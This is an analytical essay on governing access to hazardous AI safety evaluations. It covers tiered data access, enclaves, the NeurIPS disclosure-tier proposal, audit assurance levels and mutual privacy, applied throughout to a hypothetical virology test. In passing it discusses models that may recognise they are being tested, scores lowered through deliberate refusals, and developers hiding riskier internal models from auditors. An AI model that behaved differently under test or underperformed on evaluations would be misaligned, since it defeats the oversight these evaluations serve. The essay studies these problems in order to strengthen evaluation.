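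The authors left sensitive details out of the version they first submitted to *Science* and explained why. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper *The Tech*, reports that the journal rejected that version because the description was too vague to make the study reproducible. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the project's leaders, gives a milder account in the podcast, saying that the peer reviewers asked for some of the withheld details. Both accounts can be true, since journals often reject a paper and later accept a revised one.

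The team then proposed a tiered-access system, which *Science* accepted. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz's own account, says that, to the team's knowledge, no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system for an information hazard before. The 2021 life-science standard allows controlled access to data only if the journal explicitly agrees, as *Science* did here.

#### Who gets what

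The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, handles the requests. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms and then receive the files.

In the podcast, Tessa Alexanian, technical lead at IBBIS and a co-author of the study, describes three tiers of material: the redesigned protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software caught, and the code. The second tier shows that hazard depends on what a reader can combine, since the yes-or-no results are harmless by themselves but not alongside the sequences.

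The virology test could have similar tiers. The questions alone would reveal something, the questions with the answer key would reveal more, and the model's full answers might contain whole laboratory procedures. Outside virologists would need only the lowest tier to check the key, since they would answer the questions without seeing it.

Alexanian says the team focused more on what should disqualify applicants than on what should qualify them. Most people should get access if they have a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. This is important for reproducibility because the people most likely to find a mistake may also be the least welcome, and a data holder that never had to explain a refusal could easily exclude them.

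The system also has to outlast the people who set it up. It has rules for declassifying material when the risk falls and for handing the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently. By comparison, "data available upon request" usually depends on one author, who may change jobs or stop answering email.

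IBBIS is a better gatekeeper than the authors alone, although it isn't fully independent, since Alexanian helped write the study and Microsoft provided the endowment. The virology developer could improve on this by choosing a holder that had no part in writing the test. Its non-disclosure terms should also cover the questions but not the results of a rerun. Otherwise, an approved researcher who got 66% instead of 58% might not be free to tell anyone.

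The long deliberation made the study more open. Alexanian points out that the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the team had left out of its December 2024 preprint. For each item, the team asked whether publishing it would add to the risk, given what a malicious person could already do with public tools. Evaluators could apply the same test to each question instead of withholding the whole set.

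#### What outsiders have checked

There appears to be no public count of requests to IBBIS, and no outside group appears to have published a reproduction. This doesn't show that the system has failed, since the paper is only a year old, Alexanian called the process a pilot, and somebody may have checked the results without writing about it. But an access system that nobody uses gives readers no more assurance than withholding the materials entirely. Publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals, along with the typical wait, would show whether the system works without revealing anything hazardous.

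An approved researcher could probably reproduce only part of the study. The AI design tools were open-source, so with the team's code and data the researcher could regenerate sequences and recount how many the screening software had caught. Screening the sequences again would also require the versions of the software that the team tested. At least one belongs to a company, RTX BBN Technologies, and the unpatched versions may be as hard to obtain as a retired model checkpoint.

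A second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026), also withholds its supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directs requests to IBBIS. Largely the same team wrote both papers, so this shows that the system can be reused, but not that researchers outside the team find it useful.

The original study was done entirely on computers, so even the withheld files couldn't show whether the redesigned proteins would work. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann et al., 2025) reports laboratory tests of harmless proteins instead. The tests showed that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted structure without necessarily keeping its activity. The paper concludes that the AI tools of the time couldn't reliably produce proteins that both worked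 and escaped screening.

The test proteins are a proxy benchmark, a harmless public stand-in for a hazardous test. Other laboratories can use them without asking IBBIS for anything, but they have to assume that safe proteins respond to redesign much as dangerous ones do. Wittmann and Horvitz also took part in this study, so it isn't an independent replication.

### Sending out the files or bringing in the code

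IBBIS sends files to approved researchers. Some older systems for private data do the same, while others keep the files in one place and either let researchers use them there or only run code that researchers submit.

ImmPort, a US database of immunology studies, lets researchers download a controlled dataset after they verify their identity, obtain approval for their intended use and sign an agreement. In September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2025) announced common security standards for its controlled-access repositories, partly to comply with rules that keep sensitive American data from "countries of concern".

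Downloading the data has become expensive as a result. USC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), a summary for the university's researchers, says that the standards apply to 43 repositories and that users must meet more than 110 security controls before they download anything. It advises researchers to include the cost in their grant proposals, but someone who only wants to check another team's result often has no grant for that work.

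The alternative is an enclave, a secure computer system in which approved researchers can analyse data but can't copy them out. O'Neil and Deacy's *Getting & Managing Data Access* describes the one at N3C, a US collection of health records from millions of patients. N3C approves each person for each project, and someone reviews all results before they leave the enclave. All of Us, an NIH programme that gathers health data from volunteers, also has researchers work on individual records in its own cloud system. SOMAR, an archive of social-media data, offers the datasets it hosts itself, such as a study of the 2020 US election, only inside an enclave.

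OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on patients' medical records, lets researchers analyse the records without seeing them. Researchers write their code using invented records, and the platform runs it on the real ones. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of the code it has run, so outsiders can see how people use the data.

Each of these systems requires a checker to apply for access. The French agency cascad checks results on readers' behalf. If a study uses confidential data, a cascad reviewer can enter the secure centre that holds them, run the study's code and certify whether it gives the published results. The certificate is a precise form of attestation because the reviewer has rerun the analysis. But it doesn't cover the quality of the method, so it wouldn't have exposed the flaw in the leukaemia knowledge bank.

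#### Which arrangement suits a test set

Enclaves protect patient records well because nobody can memorise a million of them. But a virologist who spends an afternoon reading 200 hazardous questions may remember the most dangerous one, and reviewing outgoing files can't prevent that. For a hazardous test set, the choice of readers therefore matters more than the security of the enclave. The safest option is for only a computer to process the questions, and several useful checks can be done this way.

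The table lists the minimum access needed for each check of the virology test, assuming that an independent holder has the material and can query the tested checkpoint.

| Check | Least access needed | What the checker takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Recount the 116 correct answers | A redacted log | The log |
| Rerun the test | The checker's code runs on the holder's computers | The score and the verdict on each item |
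| Look for mistakes in the key | Virologists answer the questions inside an enclave | The number of disagreements |
| Regrade the model's answers | Experts read the questions, key and answers inside an enclave | The new grades |
| Write fresh questions of similar difficulty | Virologists read a random sample inside an enclave | The new questions, after a hazard review |
| Run the test on other models independently | A copy of the questions and key | Everything |

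Only the last check requires sending the files to someone else. A government institute that tests many developers' models has a good reason to ask for a copy, but a researcher who doubts one published score doesn't. Each copy also adds a risk of a leak, and the original holder can't take it back when an approval expires.

Researchers who send code to run on restricted questions can miss grading errors because they can't see the questions or answers. A harness that works on invented questions will probably run on the real ones, but its author won't notice if the grader misreads a common abbreviation in the answer key. Someone with permission to read the failures still has to check them. Research on patient data has the same problem to some extent, although researchers can debug their programs on invented records because real records have a known format.

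### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (*Science*, February 2026), proposes a way to govern the data used to train biological AI models. It builds on an appeal that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference on the risks of biotechnology. The appeal asked for measures, including a system of data access, to prevent the use of AI systems for purposes such as developing bioweapons.

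The proposal sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much a dataset is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. Each level has corresponding technical restrictions, and the great majority of biological data would stay open. The proposal would also set rules for new data, so that laboratories know how to handle sensitive data before they produce it, and would require regular reviews of the levels as understanding of the risk improves.

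The Biosecurity Data Levels concern training data, whereas a test set is mainly used for evaluation. The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, while the IBBIS tiers depend on how much work the material would save a malicious person. These two criteria can give opposite results for the virology test.

A developer that relied on the data levels alone might release a set of 200 short questions and answers too freely. The levels might place the set low because it is very little training data. A language model trained on it would mostly memorise the answers, which would spoil the test without making the model much more dangerous. But a person whose experiment keeps failing could learn the missing step from just one of the questions and its answer.

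Under the logic of the data levels, transcripts could need stricter protection than the test that produced them. Suppose the developer tests 20 checkpoints on 200 questions about a hazardous subject and collects five answers to each question every time. If 58% of the 20,000 answers are right, the archive contains about 11,600 that the grader has already marked as correct. Together, these would make a convenient training set, even though no single answer may be alarming.

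Still, evaluators could borrow the idea of assigning a level to each item. Suppose reviewers find that only 60 of the 200 virology questions are hazardous and allow any registered researcher to use the other 140. With one answer per question and the same variability as before, two runs on those 140 questions should agree within 6.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the full set. This loss of precision is small, but the 60 restricted questions are probably the most relevant to the threshold claim, which is a greater problem. The developer should therefore report the scores for the two parts separately.

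Assigning the levels while writing the questions would also help. Authors could then put hazardous details in separate items instead of spreading them through the set, and avoid some of the long deliberation that delayed the Paraphrase Project.

### Managed access to biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, January 2026) addresses the tools themselves, such as AI models that design proteins. It was written for NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. "Managed access" means much the same as controlled access. The framework's tiers take account of how risky a tool is and what kind of access a user wants, such as using it through an API or holding a copy. The framework also covers how to verify that the user is legitimate.

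Carter and Butchello give two reasons for managing access. It makes misuse less likely, and it gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. The second reason favours access through an API, because a provider can log the requests it receives but can't see what happens on somebody else's computer.

NTI's framework wouldn't cover the 200 virology questions, because they aren't a tool. It fits the checkpoint better, particularly a version with its safeguards off, although the checkpoint is a general-purpose model and the framework is for biological ones. Rerunning the virology test requires two kinds of restricted material, the questions and the model, and approval for one needn't include the other. Virologists can check the answer key without access to a model that doesn't refuse, and engineers can run the harness on that model without reading the questions. If the holder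 separates these jobs, few people will have both the hazardous questions and a system that can answer more than half of them.

The framework's distinction between types of access also suggests that the holder should vary its checks by type. Someone who sends code and receives a score could pass a simple identity check, while someone who wants a copy of the questions should be reviewed by the full committee. If every applicant has to pass the strictest check, people with modest requests may give up.

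Others want to control access to data and tools together. In an NTI commentary, Yassif supports managed access for high-risk data too, including information about human pathogens that could be used to train or fine-tune new models. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, proposes that the US government build a managed-access system for biological data, which could connect separate databases without moving their contents to one place. It argues that this would make the data easier to use as well as safer, because American biological data are now spread across many collections that don't work together.

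### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Access controls cause delays, and in an outbreak a few days can matter. The data levels proposed in *Science* prompted the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). It praises both proposals but asks how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when they might have applied to much of the new data.

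Delays in getting access can be a serious problem for urgent research. Scientists in China made the genome of the new coronavirus public on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days later. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for researchers who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform of biological AI models, warns that approval may take up to 30 days. A 30-day wait would have been far too long for vaccine designers in January 2020, even if every application had eventually been approved.

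The proposers answer this objection with fast review and a right of appeal. Fast review would meet most of the objection, but only if the reviewers are already in place and have agreed on what counts as an emergency. An appeal can correct a wrong decision, but it adds to the delay. A safer rule for an outbreak would be to approve laboratories in advance, give them new data immediately and review it afterwards. That would still exclude scientists nobody had thought to approve, and in early 2020 useful work came from many places.

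CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, evidently thinks that speed and control are compatible. It is building managed access into its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system for responding to outbreaks, and treats managed access as the foundation for further safeguards. Because CEPI's purpose is to get vaccines made quickly, its choice is some evidence that such controls are compatible with speed, though the system has not yet been tested in a pandemic.

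The objection to controlled access is weaker for a withheld test set than for genome data. Most genome data are open today, so new controls would take away access that scientists already have. Controlled access would let more people see the virology questions, which are currently withheld, and no vaccine depends on those questions.

Delay can still do harm because it favours the developer. If the virology developer plans to release its model in ten days and an outside checker has to wait 30 days for approval, the check will come too late to affect the release decision. The holder could avoid this by approving a few checkers before the test begins and renewing their approval every year. The checkers could then start work on the day the developer has a score.

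## Disclosure tiers that limit what may be claimed

Approved checkers can't help if the developer denies them access. The virology developer could show its questions to nobody, publish the 58% result and still call its model safe to release. In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS stop publishing such conclusions. Under their proposal, the developer could keep its evidence secret but would have to make a weaker claim.

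### Three tiers and three labels

The proposal covers published claims that one of the most capable general-purpose models falls below a level of concern, has adequate safeguards or is safe to release. It leaves out warnings that a model is dangerous, which is reasonable because developers usually have less to gain from them.

For each claim, authors ask whether they can publish the artifacts without raising the risk of misuse. If they can, the claim belongs in T1 (public disclosure), the default. If they can't, they ask whether a qualified panel could review the artifacts in confidence. If one could, the claim belongs in T2 (controlled disclosure). Otherwise, it belongs in T3 (restricted disclosure).

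| Tier | Who sees the artifacts | Label on the paper | What the virology developer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Everyone | Publicly Reproducible | "The model is below our level of concern" |
| T2 | A confidential panel | Confidentially Reviewed | The same, within limits that the panel recommends |
| T3 | Nobody outside | Restricted Claim | "The model scored 58% on a private test" |

Under the central rule, authors may keep a T3 claim in the paper as context, but they can't use it to show that a model is below a threshold or safe to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling", which means weakening a conclusion until the accessible evidence can support it.

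The rule limits what developers can claim when they withhold evidence, without forcing anyone to publish a hazardous question. It is hard on honest developers who can't share their evidence, but readers can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Its main weakness is that readers can still infer a claim the paper isn't allowed to make. If a paper reports a score of 58% and mentions a threshold of 65% in the next sentence, most readers will draw the forbidden conclusion themselves. Reviewers should therefore require the paper to state that the result doesn't support a release decision.

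The labels imitate the badges that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards to papers. ACM has separate badges for artifacts that are publicly available, artifacts that reviewers have examined, and results that another team has obtained again. Reviewers may examine artifacts that never become public, so ACM already has something like T2. But the proposed labels blur ACM's distinction between public artifacts and confirmed results. A paper could be labeled "Publicly Reproducible" because its artifacts are public, even if nobody has tried to reproduce the result.

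### An inventory for the virology test

In the first year of the plan, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist for authors. The first is whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, and most authors could answer no within minutes. Authors who answer yes would have to prepare a claim inventory, which may take several hours. For each claim, the inventory lists the tier and the reasons for it, the claim's scope, and the uncertainty of its numbers. It also records whether the authors have supplied the prompts, grading instructions and checkpoint identifiers.

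The virology developer's inventory might look like this:

| Claim | Tier and reason | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A. The model gave 116 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, and refused 30 questions | T1, because the log contains nothing hazardous | Redacted log and harness, to everyone |
| B. The model is below our 65% level of concern | T2, because the questions could help someone misuse a virus | Questions, key, answers, grading instructions, reasons for the threshold and access to the checkpoint, to the panel |
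| C. Our specialists tried stronger prompts and couldn't raise the score | T3, because our prompting methods are trade secrets | None |

A reviewer should reject the reason given for C, trade secrecy. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow one suitable specialist to review proprietary material in confidence if it contains nothing hazardous. Otherwise, the full panel can review it. Trade secrecy therefore justifies T2 at most.

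If the developer still refuses to show its prompting methods, B is weakened too, because C is the only evidence that the developer tried hard to raise the score. The five checklist questions should also cover which claims depend on which others. Otherwise, a developer could present B as a reviewed claim even though reviewers can't check part of its support.

Each claim also needs a scope statement with four parts: the system tested, the environment, the other components in use, and the remaining uncertainty. For B, the developer might write:

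> We tested the released checkpoint offline, with its content filters off but its trained refusals in place. It could search the web and had a standard prompt. An AI model graded the answers, and we counted refusals as wrong. We ran the test once, and the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 65%. Outside virologists disagreed with the grader on four of 50 answers. We didn't check whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

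Reviewers treat a claim as limited in scope if the statement is missing, whatever the claim's tier. Here the statement shows that B is too broad, because the tested model still refuses some questions.

### The confidential panel

In the second year, NeurIPS would try out a panel of five to seven people on at most five papers. Members would serve for three years and read the artifacts in a secure environment, with access logs and no local copies. A host such as a government AI institute would provide the environment. The conference's senior programme committee would choose the host by subject, so a claim about biological weapons would go to an institute with biologists.

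The choice of host is important because the panel may lack knowledge of the subject being tested. Its academic members have to work on machine learning, AI safety or measurement theory, so they may not include a virologist. If the host doesn't supply one, the panel can examine the virology test's statistics and scope but not its answer key.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take 200 to 300 panel-hours, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. Each member would have roughly six to 12 hours per paper. A member who did nothing but read the 200 virology questions would have about two to four minutes for each. The panel could read the documents closely and check a random sample of answers, but it couldn't write new questions or search for better prompts.

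After the review, the panel publishes an adequacy statement of 200 to 500 words. It covers whether the tier was appropriate, any caveats, how the authors should limit their claims, who stepped aside because of a conflict of interest, and which host was involved. For the virology test, the central part might read:

> Claim B is adequately supported only for the released model with its refusals in place. The model was correct on 68% of the questions it attempted, so the claim shouldn't extend to a version without refusals. The confidence interval reaches the threshold. We recommend replacing "below our level of concern" with "scored 58% in one run".

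Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote a less severe example about an imaginary model. Their panel finds the claim that the model is below the threshold "adequately supported within the stated scope", with three caveats. The developer hadn't included the grader's errors in its threshold calculation, hadn't tested the model as an agent with tools, and hadn't checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

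If the grader's 8% disagreement rate with human graders held across all 2,400 prompts in the hypothetical test, humans would disagree with about 192 of its verdicts. Whether this matters depends on how close the score was to the threshold, and the example's public summary gives neither number. An adequacy statement should always include the gap between the score and the threshold, which is rarely hazardous information.

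The checklist includes T2 from the first year, but the panel doesn't start until the second, so for a year authors could put a claim in T2 without any outsider having to see the evidence. The panel might also have more than five papers to choose from in the pilot year, and the plan for handling extra demand begins only in the third year. The simplest remedy is to treat every T2 claim as T3 until someone has signed an adequacy statement.

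### Where controlled disclosure ends

Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an example of T3. But their worked example of T2 is a red-teaming claim about the same weapons, and their T2 rules require the full panel whenever such material is present. That requirement would be pointless if the subject alone put a claim in T3.

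The fact that the test is live doesn't explain much of the difference. A panel can read the fixed set of offline prompts in the T2 example, but the transcript of a live test is also a fixed document once the test is over. Live tests do differ in that experts may improvise, so the record may contain working procedures that nobody planned to produce.

T2 and T3 differ in whether a qualified panel can review the artifacts, which depends on the reviewers as well as the material. A university panel may have no lawful way to see a classified AI evaluation on nuclear topics, while a government institute with cleared staff may be able to read it and sign a statement. The same evaluation would then be T3 if the university hosted the review and T2 if the institute did, and it could move from T3 to T2 when a suitable host joined.

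The developer shouldn't make this decision alone, since it knows its artifacts but not what every host can handle. For the virology test, the developer could ask the host to consider each artifact separately. The panel might read the questions and the key, while only the host's biologists read transcripts that contain complete laboratory procedures. Claim B would remain in T2 as long as someone independent had seen each part it relied on.

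### Gaming, capture and publishing elsewhere

A developer that wants both secrecy and a strong claim will try to get into T2 even when it could publish its artifacts. Under Vishwarupe and colleagues' scheme, authors must therefore justify T2 in writing, and reviewers can challenge their reasons. A weak justification leads to a request for revision. If the authors refuse to accept a lower tier, the reviewers weaken the claim in their summary. A paper that requests T2 in bad faith is rejected without further review. The programme committee assigns the host, so authors can't choose a lenient one.

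These are sensible measures against a bad choice of tier, but they do less about authors who deny making any safety claim. Ordinary reviewers are supposed to flag such papers, though they can easily miss an implied claim, such as a score placed beside a threshold.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that the pool of qualified reviewers is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They would exclude academics who had received funding from a frontier developer in the past 24 months, and anyone who had written a paper with a submission's authors in the past five years. These rules would shrink the pool further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, has 48 authors, many of them the kind of people such a panel needs. If one of them joined a developer and submitted a paper soon afterwards, the five-year rule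 would exclude the other 47.

The proposal is also inconsistent about who may serve. The main text limits membership to independent academics and staff of government AI institutes, while an appendix also admits evaluators such as METR if no single developer provides most of their funding. The appendix's rule is better because these evaluators have more practice with this work than most academics.

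Anonymity makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. The host would know who wrote a paper, but the panel would receive a package without names. Members can't declare a conflict with authors they can't identify, so the host would have to check for conflicts. Since few companies build frontier models, the panel would often guess the developer anyway, and revealing the name would probably do less harm than missing a conflict.

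Reliable panellists may also be hard to find. NeurIPS (2026) reports that around 35% of reviewers in its 2025 Position Paper Track were unresponsive, which delayed decisions. At that rate, a panel of five to seven would lose about two members. Payment and fixed terms should help, and Vishwarupe and colleagues assume that panellists will receive an honorarium.

The most serious objection is that developers can publish elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. They add that if a developer can't meet even the T2 requirements, that is useful information about the claim.

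That reply works for research papers, but developers make most of their threshold claims in model cards, on the day of release. Full papers for the 2026 NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets Track were due on 6 May, and the conference isn't until December. A developer that submitted its virology result in May could release the model long before then. The panel could correct the published record but would have little influence on the release.

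A regulator or a company's own board could also apply the rule about claims, by requiring that an outsider see any evidence before it is used in a model card to justify a release. That would affect the release decision directly, which the NeurIPS version mostly can't do.

### What NeurIPS has adopted

NeurIPS doesn't appear to have accepted the paper or adopted any part of the framework, and nobody seems to have published a detailed response. This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because the Position Paper Track, which Vishwarupe and colleagues had in mind, received 969 submissions this year, and the conference had already set its 2026 rules when the paper came out in May.

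The NeurIPS (2026) rules for the Evaluations and Datasets Track regulate datasets rather than claims. Authors may keep part of a test private, for example to avoid contamination, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution. They may restrict access to a dataset only if this is necessary for the public good. The process for requesting access must be open to a large section of the public, provide quick responses and be guaranteed to last for many years. Any other dataset must be public by the deadline for the final version of the paper, or NeurIPS may remove the paper.

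A paper that introduced the 200 virology questions would probably fail these tests. Access through a committee that vets every applicant, like the one at IBBIS, could be quick and permanent but would hardly be open to a large section of the public. A developer could instead submit a paper about a new training method to the main track and mention its private 58% in passing. The dataset rules wouldn't apply to that paper, even though its safety claim would be harder to check.

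NeurIPS has also made reproducibility papers an official part of the conference. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, authors must first get such a paper accepted by the journal TMLR, and a careful failure to reproduce a result counts as a contribution. The topics include the reproducibility of AI agents and AI systems. This gives researchers a reason to check published work, but they still need access to the artifacts.

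The conference's Position Paper Track suggests that it could enforce a stricter rule. The track required people to write their papers substantially themselves. After running a detector of AI-written text, NeurIPS (2026) decided to reject 178 submissions and to ask for evidence of human work on another 123, whose authors had to give the organisers a version history or lose their place. NeurIPS was thus willing to demand evidence that readers would never see and to penalise authors who withheld it. However, a version history is much easier to judge than a virology test, and it isn't dangerous.

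### Outside readers of unredacted risk reports

Something close to T2 already happens outside conferences. Anthropic has external reviewers read unredacted versions of its risk reports and comment publicly on the redactions. METR has done such reviews. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite this arrangement as an example of the confidential review they want.

Such a reviewer can tell whether the blacked-out passages change the conclusion, which the public can't. Suppose the virology developer's full report mentions two further runs, with scores of 63% and 66%, and the public version omits them as "sensitive". The reviewer would notice the omission and could object in public without revealing any of the questions.

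But the reviewer is still checking documents, so they can't notice an extra run that the full report leaves out. There is also no equivalent of the T3 rule, so if the reviewer objects, the developer may be embarrassed but can still release the model and keep the disputed sentence in its report. However, a company can arrange a review before or soon after a release, while a NeurIPS panel would have to follow the conference calendar.

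### How much the outsider checked

Readers can't tell from the label "Confidentially Reviewed" whether the outside reviewer spent an afternoon with a report or three months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues address this with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far an audit rules out error and deception. The table's final column applies each level to the virology test. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

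| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What this could add to the 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several checkpoints through an interface, with filters on or off, and some internal information | Results on the auditor's own private questions |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of test logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | A rerun of a sample of the developer's tests, and a check that the audited model is the deployed one |
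| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, with continuous monitoring | Evidence that no major training run remained hidden |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and unannounced inspections | Evidence that holds even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors |

AAL-1 audits already exist. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible today. Some of them work for organisations that might carry out such audits and so could benefit from the recommendation.

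The NeurIPS panel, with 40 to 60 hours per paper, would do less than an AAL-1 audit in most respects. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors repeat some of the developer's own evaluations, so it comes closest to reproduction as life scientists understand it. These auditors can also detect a developer that reports only its favourable results, but they assume that the tests they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

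Even an accurate result for one checkpoint can mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. The virology developer might have a well-tested public model and an internal version without refusals that scores 70%. A claim inventory wouldn't reveal the internal version, because authors list only the claims they want to make. To find it, auditors would have to look at the whole company.

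Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. If the virology developer gave its model a new search tool, for example, findings from before the change would no longer count. A label on a conference paper does not expire, so "Confidentially Reviewed" could still be attached to the 58% years after the tested checkpoint had gone out of use. Adding the checkpoint's identifier and the review date to the label would partly fix this.

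The two proposals also treat refusal differently. Under the T3 rule, evidence that nobody may see gives a claim no support. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors can. If a developer hid its virology answers only to avoid embarrassment, it would then lose its claim and the auditors would also count the refusal against it.

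## Testing a closed model with closed prompts

So far the virology developer has owned both the model and the questions. Suppose instead that a government institute writes 200 virology questions and won't show them to the developer, because the developer could train its next model on them. The developer won't share its model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the whole product. The developer could read the questions if the test ran on its servers, and somebody could steal the weights if it ran at the institute.

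Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. In their definition, each side has a private set P, which it wants to hide from the other, and a required set R, which it needs from the other. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem is mutual when neither overlap is empty:

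P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluating institute needs a version of the model without trained refusals and a reliable identifier for the checkpoint, but the developer may want to keep both to itself. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version that sells best may not do best in an audit, so the developer has an incentive to submit a different version from the one it sells.

The second overlap is less obvious because the developer doesn't need to know the questions, only that the institute stays within agreed limits and protects what it learns. The easiest way to check this is to watch the institute's queries, which reveals the questions. A method that gave the developer the same assurance without showing it the queries would remove the conflict.

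Evaluators also have reason to hide their scoring rules. If the developer knew that the institute counts refusals as wrong answers, it could lower the model's score by making the model refuse more often. A developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its model, so it wouldn't need software to detect the test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

The public can't judge the quality of secret tests. Bucknall and colleagues accept this and suggest that an accreditation body could vet evaluators, or that evaluators could be more open about tests in less sensitive fields. They also discuss a complaint from Anthropic, which wrote after an audit by ARC (now METR) that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators sometimes have to rediscover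 what the developer already knows. But losing the developer's help matters when the claim is that a model is below a threshold, because weak elicitation lowers the score. The institute could recover much of that help by showing the developer a few invented questions and asking how best to prompt the model.

### Access to restricted models today

Outside evaluators commonly test a model through an API on the developer's own servers. In early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues listed privileges that some evaluators received, such as higher rate limits, subsidised use and permission to fine-tune the model, and noted that the precise terms weren't public. A specialist can now get considerably more access, as SecureBio did for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which covers several checkpoints and a variant without refusals. Still, little is public about how many days testers usually get, whether they can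 read the model's hidden reasoning or whether the developer keeps their queries.

Government institutes have formal agreements with AI developers. *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (THE Journal, 2024) reports that the US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as the first of their kind.

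SecureBio doesn't let developers remove unfavourable findings from its reports, but a developer that dislikes the findings can refuse the next test. Bucknall and colleagues observe that access is voluntary and developers can withdraw without consequences, so evaluators have little bargaining power over the depth of access or their own privacy.

Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep a customer's queries. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. When the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3, they used a "semi-private" set of puzzles and kept the fully private set away from the company's API rather than rely on such promises. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a technical alternative, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that contracts and zero-logging rules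 have long kept outside prompts confidential, which may well be true but which an evaluator has no way to confirm.

### When two bodies test the same model

Two independent tests of the same restricted model could partly make up for the public's lack of access, if someone compares the results. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have run joint exercises. UK AISI describes one on AI agents, in which Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. The exercise used public benchmarks on both open and closed models. It aimed to study testing methods rather than to compare scores, partly because earlier exercises had found that small changes in method can greatly affect the results. UK AISI reports that at a later Network meeting in San Diego, members couldn't agree on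 how flexible a report template for outside evaluators should be.

Tests of the newest restricted models are harder to compare. Vishwarupe and colleagues list evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview by AISI and by CETaS, a British security research centre, but they think third parties still cannot reproduce the safety claims. In 2026 two evaluators separately tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, each with its own private prompts. The technical report on both tests (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, in *Double Blind Evals*) gives no scores.

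None of these cases provides two independent scores on the same closed questions. The nearest substitute would be for two institutes to test the same checkpoint on 200 questions each and publish both results. With the variability assumed for the virology test, scores up to 9.7 points apart would be consistent with each other.

### What EU law adds

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator power that voluntary evaluators lack. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols.

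Signatories to the final Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act published in July 2025, agree to bring in independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give evaluation teams suitable access, for instance to a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The Code's standard for rigorous evaluation includes reproducibility. But developers report the evidence to the Commission's AI Office, so an evaluation can satisfy the Code even if nobody else could repeat it.

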